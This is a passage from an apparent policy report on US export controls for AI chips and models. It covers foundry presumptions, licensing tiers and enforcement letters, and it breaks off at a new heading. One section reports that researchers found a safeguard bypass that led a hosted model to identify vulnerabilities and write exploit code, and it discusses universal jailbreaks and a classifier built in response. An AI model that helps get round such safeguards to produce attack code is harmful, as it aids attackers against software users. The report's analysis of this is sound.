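Some products also belong under another entry because of their other functions. For example, a network appliance that encrypts traffic and contains a listed AI chip might qualify, as an encryption item, for a licence exception with fairly easy terms. The ".z" sub-entries prevent the AI chip from being exported under those terms. The exporter may therefore need to file a formal request about the encryption, which goes to a coordinator at Fort Meade, the home of the National Security Agency, and separately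 establish the chip's performance.

The term "specially designed" matters most for parts. Many entries cover a machine and its specially designed components without naming each component, which saves officials from listing every valve in a chipmaking tool. The definition first covers parts for use in or with the listed item, then releases some of them. For example, it releases a part that has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in an uncontrolled product that is or has been in production.

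Suppose a supplier makes a valve for an uncontrolled industrial machine and moves two bolt holes so that it fits a controlled etching tool. The valve performs exactly as before, but its fit has changed. The supplier can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to treat the change as insignificant. Officials from Commerce, State and Defense then consider how minor the change is, what the valve contributes to the tool's performance and how much it has in common with the uncontrolled version. All three departments must agree to release the valve, so one objection keeps it controlled. The review takes a lot of senior officials' time for such a small change, and most suppliers would probably find it easier to redesign the bracket.

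The wording can also be too narrow. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entries for items "designed or modified" to improve the precision of certain lithography machines, because such upgrades might not count as specially designed components. Small drafting errors also matter. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) complained that BIS had left "specially designed" out of an entry for chipmaking software, although the explanation published with the rule said the entry would include it.

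### The foundry presumption

A foundry often has only the customer's word for how a chip performs. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. Another company may then package the chip by mounting and connecting the finished dies. A die with modest performance can therefore end up beside several others in a product well above the limit.

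In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet 3A090, and the warning did not help a foundry with an order for chips that had just under 50 billion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof in its January 2025 rule by presuming that certain chips fall under 3A090.a. The presumption applies when a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, points out that BIS also presumes the chip to be designed or marketed for data centres. Otherwise, a designer could defeat the 3A090.a presumption for a smaller chip just by saying it was for laptops.

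The January text gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

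BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packaging companies. Authorised designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country that BIS lists, and cannot have a parent company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about their business and products, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter.

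Under the presumption, the government does not have to prove how fast a chip is. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager. Only a few foundries can make such chips, so BIS can collect reports on many designers from a few companies. It also gets those reports before a chip turns up in the wrong country, at which point investigators would have to reconstruct the order from shipping records.

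Designers and manufacturers bear much of the burden. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule covered chips far too small to train AI models, and asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. Three such dies in one package would approach the 30 billion limit, but the association offered to exclude chips with high-bandwidth memory or direct connections between dies from the exemption, which would address most of that concern.

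The association also asked for relief for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These wafers typically yield a few hundred dies per design, too few to build a useful AI system, yet each submission requires the full paperwork. As a fallback, the association proposed a ceiling of 600 dies or ten wafers per end user on each shared run.

Its complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. If the designer was neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needed the packager's attestation before sending it the wafers, so the packager had to vouch for the finished product before it existed, using details that only the foundry could supply.

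The association also wanted BIS to ignore "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the manufacturing process run evenly. BIS uses a cruder formula that assumes the designer has filled the whole die, so a half-empty die counts as a full one. This makes the transistor count easy for a foundry to calculate but overstates it for designers who leave space.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also took on the work of vetting designers. From 13 April 2026, a designer was due to keep authorised status for only 180 days after applying for approval, whether or not officials had reached a decision. Six days before that date, BIS postponed the change to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process applications. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) predicts 75 more advisory opinions and 20 more approved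 designers as a result. It puts the paperwork for the opinions at 38 hours in total, or about half an hour each, which seems very little for an application that has to set out a company's ownership and record-keeping. The estimate covers applicants' time but not the time officials need to check the applications.

In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption, saying it wanted oversight of companies that are in certain countries and use advanced chip factories elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean trade newspaper, gives the fullest account. A designer can no longer use the transistor attestations if it is located in, or its ultimate parent is based in, a country BIS already treated as a concern for AI chips, such as China or Russia, or one of the five countries added that month, which include Malaysia. It can now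 overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status.

According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from using a front company in Southeast Asia to have chips made in South Korea or Taiwan, with each chip kept below the transistor limit. Attestations do little to prevent this, because an attestation can be accurate without identifying who owns the designer. But the companies that used attestations were mainly smaller designers without approved status, and both front companies and honest designers in the five countries lose this route. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and they may also lose business.

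The same rule rescinded the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, so the presumption now matters mainly for shipments to places or companies for which a licence is still required.

### A camera chip from Penang

Suppose a Malaysian company in Penang designs a chip to spot defects on production lines. A Taiwanese foundry makes it using a process with non-planar transistors, and an approved South Korean company packages it. The chip performs 220 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a die of 200 square millimetres. The calculations for this example follow the actual rules.

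Part of the design came from an American supplier that first developed it for missile guidance, so it is unclear whether State or BIS has jurisdiction. The supplier asks State for a determination. If State decides that the design belongs on the munitions list, the companies need State's permission and any BIS classification is irrelevant. In this example, State finds the design to be dual-use.

The TPP is 220 × 8, or 1,760, and the performance density is 1,760 ÷ 200, or 8.8. Both exceed the 3A090.a.2 limits of 1,600 and 5.92. Because the TPP is below 4,800, the classification depends on whether the designer built or marketed the chip for data centres.

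The designer files a classification request recommending 3A991, a lightly controlled entry for lesser chips, and cites the chip's low power consumption and camera connectors. But in its brochure, the designer also offers a card with eight of the chips "for video-analytics servers". Either designing or marketing a chip for data centers is enough to lose the exemption, so BIS would have good grounds for choosing 3A090.a, and the card would then fall under 4A090. The designer could appeal, or withdraw the card and file again for a chip sold only to camera makers.

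Suppose it does the second and BIS agrees that the chip is 3A991. The foundry and the packager still start from the presumption, because the January rule listed three ways to overcome it and a favourable BIS classification is not one of them. The process fits about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, which gives the chip a count of about 20 billion. Until 18 November 2026, the South Korean packager could have attested to that figure and sent the finished chips to Penang without a licence.

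A Malaysian designer can no longer use that route, and it cannot get authorised status because Malaysia is not an eligible country. The company can apply for approval, but the January rule describes the list as being for designers that plan to produce at least one 3A090.a chip, and this company has just persuaded BIS that it has no such plans. Otherwise the packager has to apply for a licence to send the camera chips to Penang, and officials will review the application as if the chips were AI accelerators.

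## Imposing controls by letter and guidance

To fix a case like the Penang camera chip, BIS would have to amend the regulation. Officials would draft the change, other departments would comment on it, and the White House budget office would probably review it before publication. BIS can act faster by writing to tell a company that it now needs a licence, publishing guidance on how it reads an existing rule, or announcing that it will not enforce a rule. A few officials can do any of these in days, without asking the public for comment.

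Letters and guidance are especially attractive to an agency under strain. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, describes high staff turnover at BIS, a long government shutdown and slower licensing. It found the agency relatively inactive for most of the eighteen months to June 2026. In that period, the government made several of its biggest decisions about AI exports through letters, a press release and a short notice issued on a Sunday.

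### What an "is informed" letter can do

An "is informed" letter tells a company that it needs a licence for certain items or transactions, even if the published rules don't require one. Several sections of the EAR give BIS the power to send these letters, and each section covers a particular danger. Under section 744.22(b), for example, BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The item must be subject to the EAR but need not be on the control list.

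Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters usually concern particular buyers, and the government does not publish them. Commerce follows many of them with a broader public restriction, in which case the letter stops the shipments while officials write the rule.

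A letter also avoids most outside review. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, but it exempts rules addressed to one identified party about that party's own circumstances. A letter to a single company seems to qualify. But the letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with an equivalent product can keep selling until it gets its own letter, and other exporters can't read that first letter to find out what worried the government.

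### The H20 letter

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of $5.5 billion. NVIDIA (2025) reported that the actual charge for the quarter was $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments, almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the same period.

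Because the letter came without public warning, Chinese buyers could not use a long notice period to stockpile, as Huawei had done with high-bandwidth memory. A letter can impose controls quickly once officials decide to send it, but this one came about seventeen months after SemiAnalysis publicly described the chip, and by then roughly a million H20s were in China.

The letter also reduced what BIS had to prove. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes an outside group that believed Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that very likely breached the supercomputer control. To enforce that control, BIS would have needed to show what each buyer was building and what Nvidia knew about it. Under the letter, it only had to show that the chip was an H20 and was going to China.

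Imposing the control by letter was simple for the government but hurt Nvidia, which had relied on a published threshold. It was also unclear at first whether the government would grant any licences, and BIS did not publish its policy of reviewing applications case by case until January 2026, nine months after the letter.

### The Mythos and Fable letter

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and had fewer safeguards. Reuters's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its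 release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could access either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

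Lutnick relied on two powers. One was section 744.22(b), on the ground that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The other was the Export Control Reform Act's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. It comes from section 1758, the slow route onto the control list described earlier, which requires an interagency search and public comment. Neither had happened for these models. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the law allows an interim control before those steps. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and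 the name of the person who would decide.

The concern began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's account that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the administration also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

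Anthropic disputed the technical claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

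The government could still reasonably have worried about future bypasses. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. The company also expected someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found something worse than Anthropic described.

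Secrecy also encouraged doubts about the government's motives. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out. The public record does not show whether they were, and an unexplained order to one company does little to resolve the question.

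Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would halt. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

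Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the annex at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining diversion risk, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

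By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. The letter thus led to safety commitments that no published rule required, but other developers could not tell what they would have to offer in the same position.

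Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that licensing includes formal approval from State, Defense and Energy, but that "is informed" letters follow a different process. An ordinary application to export a few servers can therefore get more scrutiny from other departments than an order that shut down a worldwide service.

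Kessler said the government acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not because of a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, was responsible for the technical work. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Members of both parties were critical. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. He also pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. He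 said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that path, which a developer might reasonably take to mean that the scheme is not entirely voluntary.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A customer who uses Fable 5 sends a request to a server and gets text back, and the model's weights do not move. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that treating this as an export conflicts with BIS's own advisory opinions on remote software use, which were still on the agency's website that month. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power, although legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power an agency already claims.

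Commerce also had trouble defining the item it was controlling. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but the June letter covered the models themselves. To count as "technology" under the EAR, a model must be information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996.

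The government's best argument is that when a model writes working attack code for someone abroad, something useful to an attacker has crossed the border, even though the model has not. Mayer Brown considers this a possible narrow reading of the letter. It would support controls on that kind of output, or on customers likely to seek it, but it does little to justify requiring a licence for every foreign user of a general-purpose model. Restrictions on Anthropic's foreign engineers are easier to justify. If they can open the source code, they receive the code itself, and BIS has long treated such releases as deemed exports.

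Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Few other arguments were available, because the Export Control Reform Act bars the usual way of challenging an agency. The order was withdrawn, which probably left the court little to decide. The November 2026 rule doesn't settle whether the government had that authority either, because it controls chips according to how a data centre uses them and does not treat access to a model as an export.

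The shutdown mattered more to foreign customers than the legal theory behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They argue that allies should now negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A control meant to keep American technology from adversaries may therefore push allied customers towards other suppliers.

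### A rule that stayed on the books

BIS used an announcement to suspend the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce said in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The status of the rescission was unclear because the web version of the release described it as "announced" and the PDF as "initiated".

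The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that a replacement reached the White House budget office in February 2026. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November.

Exporters gained immediate relief from requirements that BIS considered harmful, and the agency avoided processing applications under a system it meant to abolish. But exporters had to decide how far to rely on a press release that contradicted the regulations. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Ignoring the written rule meant relying on a promise that officials could withdraw, but a company that followed the rule could lose sales to a less cautious competitor.

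Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce argued that it was only the first step in a rulemaking and described how the agency intended to use its discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published on 12 May, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, because it applied to everyone and Commerce was already acting as if the rule had been rescinded. GAO therefore concluded that Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress, which would have had a chance to disapprove it. BIS was still applying the non-enforcement policy at the end of May.

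### Did Chinese subsidiaries have a loophole?

The most serious confusion was about a control older than the Diffusion Rule. Since 17 November 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR had required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

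In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the licence requirement for the more powerful chips, those in paragraph a of 3A090, to section 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters had to work out whether the older requirement had been suspended along with the new one. The requirement for the less powerful chips in paragraph b had not moved, so for a year it was clearer than the one for the more powerful chips.

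On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author argued that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS explained that the licence requirement for these companies had never lapsed, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy covered only the requirements that rule had added.

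Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that administration officials disagreed over whether the government had left a loophole open and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS has the better legal argument, because section 742.6 required a licence throughout and an announcement about enforcement could not repeal it. But the only text requiring a licence for these sales was by then part of the Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had publicly told its staff not to enforce. An exporter could read the announcement as GAO did, as setting the whole rule aside in practice. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to the announcement.

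BIS also made a concession in the guidance, allowing "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), Hogan Lovells interprets this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. BIS apparently thought such cases might exist. There was probably never a legal gap, but there may well have been a practical one lasting just over a year, and nobody has published a count of the chips exported without a licence during that time.

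The concession doesn't clearly protect the sellers, who may have broken a rule they believed BIS had suspended. In the guidance, BIS directs companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. On 17 June it had to confirm in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered the ".z" products, such as encryption devices containing AI chips.

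### The price of speed

Letters are easiest to justify when the danger is urgent and a few companies control the supply. The H20 fits that description well. BIS could identify the product and the destination precisely, and a warning would have set off a rush to buy. The June 2026 letter matched its stated risk much less closely, since the risk was military intelligence in a few countries and the order covered every foreigner in the world.

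A letter does not always save staff time. After the 12 June letter, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. The government also had to choose which organisations could use Mythos 5, assess new safeguards, write further letters, and deal with a lawsuit and a congressional hearing. Comparing only the time it takes to draft a letter and a regulation leaves out this work.

Public rules can also take effect faster than the case for letters implies. BIS made both its 2022 chip controls and its November 2026 rule effective before the public had commented, and it is taking comments on the 2026 rule until 19 January 2027. Public consultation therefore can't explain why the Diffusion Rule's formal rescission took so long. The replacement reached the budget office nearly nine months before the rescission, and all of that time was spent inside the government.

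A small office could still act quickly by letter, and reduce the damage, by giving each letter an expiry date, perhaps 180 days, and sending it to the other licensing departments the day it is issued. If the concern extends beyond one company, officials would have to publish a rule before the letter expires. Mayer Brown suggests adding a temporary entry for AI models to the control list once BIS can state which technical features concern it. The entry would give other developers a threshold to check their models against before release.

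Announcing that a rule won't be enforced takes even less work. In its May 2025 announcement, BIS could have listed the paragraphs it was suspending and those it was still enforcing. The licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries would have taken one line of that list.

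## Sorting destinations into licensing tiers

Governments sort destinations into licensing tiers, groups that share a licence requirement and a review policy. An AI server has the same classification whether it is going to Toronto or Shanghai, but its destination largely determines whether an official looks at the sale. For an agency with few staff, tiers are mainly a way to decide which sales officials should spend their time on.

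The licence requirement controls how many applications arrive, and the review policy affects how long each one takes and how many exporters apply. Exports to trusted countries generate no applications if they need no licence, and countries under a presumption of denial generate few. Most of the work comes from the countries in between, where officials expect to approve most sales but want to examine each one first. A government that puts too many countries in this middle group will tie up its staff with routine orders, while one that puts in too few will let smugglers ship through countries where exports aren't reviewed.

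### Country groups

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that it uses for all its controls. Group A consists mostly of allies and members of international control arrangements, and countries in A:5 get the easiest terms. Group D consists of countries that worry BIS, divided into numbered columns by reason, such as D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. A country can belong to several groups. Israel is in D:4 but also in A:6, a group of friendly countries with slightly less favourable terms than A:5.

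In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Using the existing groups saved officials from assessing every country afresh, and exporters already had the groups in their compliance software. But the groups reflected older concerns, and most Gulf states came under the AI chip controls because they were in D:4, which BIS had drawn up to control missile parts.

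### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States first tried tiers for computing power in January 1996, when the Clinton administration divided countries into four groups. It set the limits in MTOPS, the older measure of computing power described earlier.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan, most of Western Europe | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
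| 3 | China, India, Israel, Russia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, North Korea | For practically any computer |

In Tier 3, exporters had to decide whether a buyer was military or civilian, and some got it wrong. After Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, Congress added two duties in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. Several departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

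These duties depended on a computer's performance, regardless of risk. Officials had to visit a bank's computer as well as a weapons laboratory's, and the number of visits grew as computers improved. By 1999, ordinary business servers with a few processors scored above 2,000 MTOPS. GAO had reported in 1998 that a visit could confirm a computer's location but revealed little about how its owner used it. Congress had in effect decided for officials how to ration their time, and committed much of it to checks of limited value.

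Successive administrations responded by raising the licensing level, which for civilian buyers in Tier 3 went from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than any machine the rules would have blocked.

### The three groups in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, addressed that problem by counting the total computing power each buyer and country received. BIS required a licence for the more powerful AI chips, those in 3A090.a, for every destination, but created exceptions so that its staff would not have to review most sales.

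| Group | Members | How an order could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and South Korea | Usually under a licence exception, on the buyer's certificate |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Poland, Malaysia and the UAE | Low-volume exception, licence within a country cap, or validated status |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

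A buyer in the low-risk group signed one certificate covering all its later orders. In it, the buyer promised, among other things, not to let companies from outside the group rent enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS received the certificate only if the buyer was getting 253 million TPP or more, which is about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. The exception also depended on who owned the buyer, so the Tokyo office of an Indian company could not use it.

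In the middle group, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is 1,699 H100s, or about 212 servers with eight chips each. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply it by creating subsidiaries.

Officials had little chance to check these sales beforehand. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the buyer certified that it had not used up its limit, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Exporters had to notify BIS in advance only for shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 202 H100s. A buyer could have taken 200 chips from each of eight suppliers before BIS heard about any of the sales. No supplier could see what the others had sold, so only BIS could have added up the total.

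Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP (about 49,900 H100s), and would then refuse further applications. If a government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise that country's cap by up to 100 percent. But only licensed chips counted towards the cap, so thirty unrelated buyers using the low-volume exception could together have imported more in one year than the country's three-year cap.

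### Validated end users

Companies that wanted to build the largest data centres had to become validated end users, a status that lets a company receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. BIS and other departments first conduct one long review of the company's security, ownership and business in arms-embargoed countries, which replaces many small reviews. BIS had used this status for other goods before opening it to data centres in October 2024. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the status.

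The Diffusion Rule created two versions of validated end user status. A company from the low-risk group could become a "universal" validated end user and build in most of the world under a single authorisation. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power inside the low-risk group and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 in middle-group countries and 70,000 in any one of them.

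These percentages would have been hard to check. BIS would have needed an up-to-date inventory of everything the company, its parent and its subsidiaries owned worldwide, and a company close to a limit could exceed it just by retiring old servers at home.

A company from any destination other than Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could become a "national" validated end user. It then had a separate limit on the computing power it could install in each country where it built data centers. The rule set this limit at 633 million TPP (total processing performance) in early 2025, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these figures to keep the limit roughly twelve months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

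The country cap limited how much computing power BIS would license to all the ordinary buyers in a country, but validated companies' chips did not count towards it. By 2027 one validated company could have held more than six times the cap, and a country could host several such companies. So the cap mainly served to push large buyers into the validation process, where officials could set security conditions.

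### The case for the Diffusion Rule, and against it

The Bureau argued mainly that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no licence. Adding those countries one at a time would always leave others open, but a worldwide requirement would let officials see where large numbers of chips were going. The Bureau also wanted developers to train the most powerful models in places it considered safe. It thought small orders could do little harm, and it let foreign customers use American models over the internet.

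The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, asked the Trump administration to rethink the rule. Its members stood to lose sales, but several of its objections were about administering the rule. The association pointed out that India and Luxembourg got the same cap. But equal caps were easy to calculate, whereas a cap based on population or demand would have led to negotiations with more than a hundred governments.

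The association also expected companies to apply early, and for more than they needed, to claim part of the cap before their rivals. BIS had tried to prevent this by asking for purchase orders and limiting most licences to one year. But a purchase order could be conditional on the licence, so a company could still sign a large one to reserve a share of the cap. The association warned that a single large cloud company could use up a whole country's cap. This was a real risk if the company bought under ordinary licences, but a smaller one if it was a validated end user.

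The low-volume limit would soon have become outdated. The TPP of some association members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. For a chip four times as powerful as the H100, the limit of 26.9 million TPP allows only about 425 chips, so buyers of ordinary size would gradually have needed licences even if the risk they posed had not changed. Tier 3 controls came to cover business servers in the same way in the 1990s.

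The association preferred the existing country groups to a new list and complained that the middle group included more than twenty NATO allies. The count from BIS's list is 19, including Poland and Czechia, but the objection holds. Exporters had to learn a second classification of countries, and governments that considered themselves close allies found that Washington had ranked them below others.

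The association doubted that BIS had enough staff to run the system. BIS had estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions, equal to about 2 percent of the licence applications it processed in fiscal year 2023. It made the estimate to comply with paperwork law and did not say how many officials it would need to administer the country caps, certificates and validation reviews.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and allied governments. Nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced diversion.

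### The rules since 19 November 2026

The November 2026 rule combines tests of country, ownership and quantity. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and restored the earlier one for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

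The exclusion for American-owned buyers in the five added countries probably removes many of the largest orders from the queue, since American cloud companies build data centres across South-East Asia. It also puts local competitors at a disadvantage, because a Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence while an American one does not, even though the two may rent to the same customers.

Small local buyers may be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster says that BIS kept the manufacturing exception and removed several others. If the low-volume exception was among those removed, as seems likely, a Malaysian university needs a licence for a single server with eight H100s. That server has a TPP of about 127,000, less than 0.5% of the old annual limit.

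The separate control on data centres that supply companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau applies above 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s exceed. It covers such data centres anywhere, including in allied countries, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two data centres if they are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of about 111 million TPP, and each operator would remain below the limit. Using all 7,000 chips for one training run might make the sites linked, but the operators might not know about it. To detect the arrangement,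 officials would have to compare customer lists from all ten companies.

BIS also uses the tiers to put pressure on governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a more restricted country group. This pressure could save inspection work if a government starts policing its own data centres, but it could also make that government less willing to admit American inspectors.

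### The UAE and approval by name

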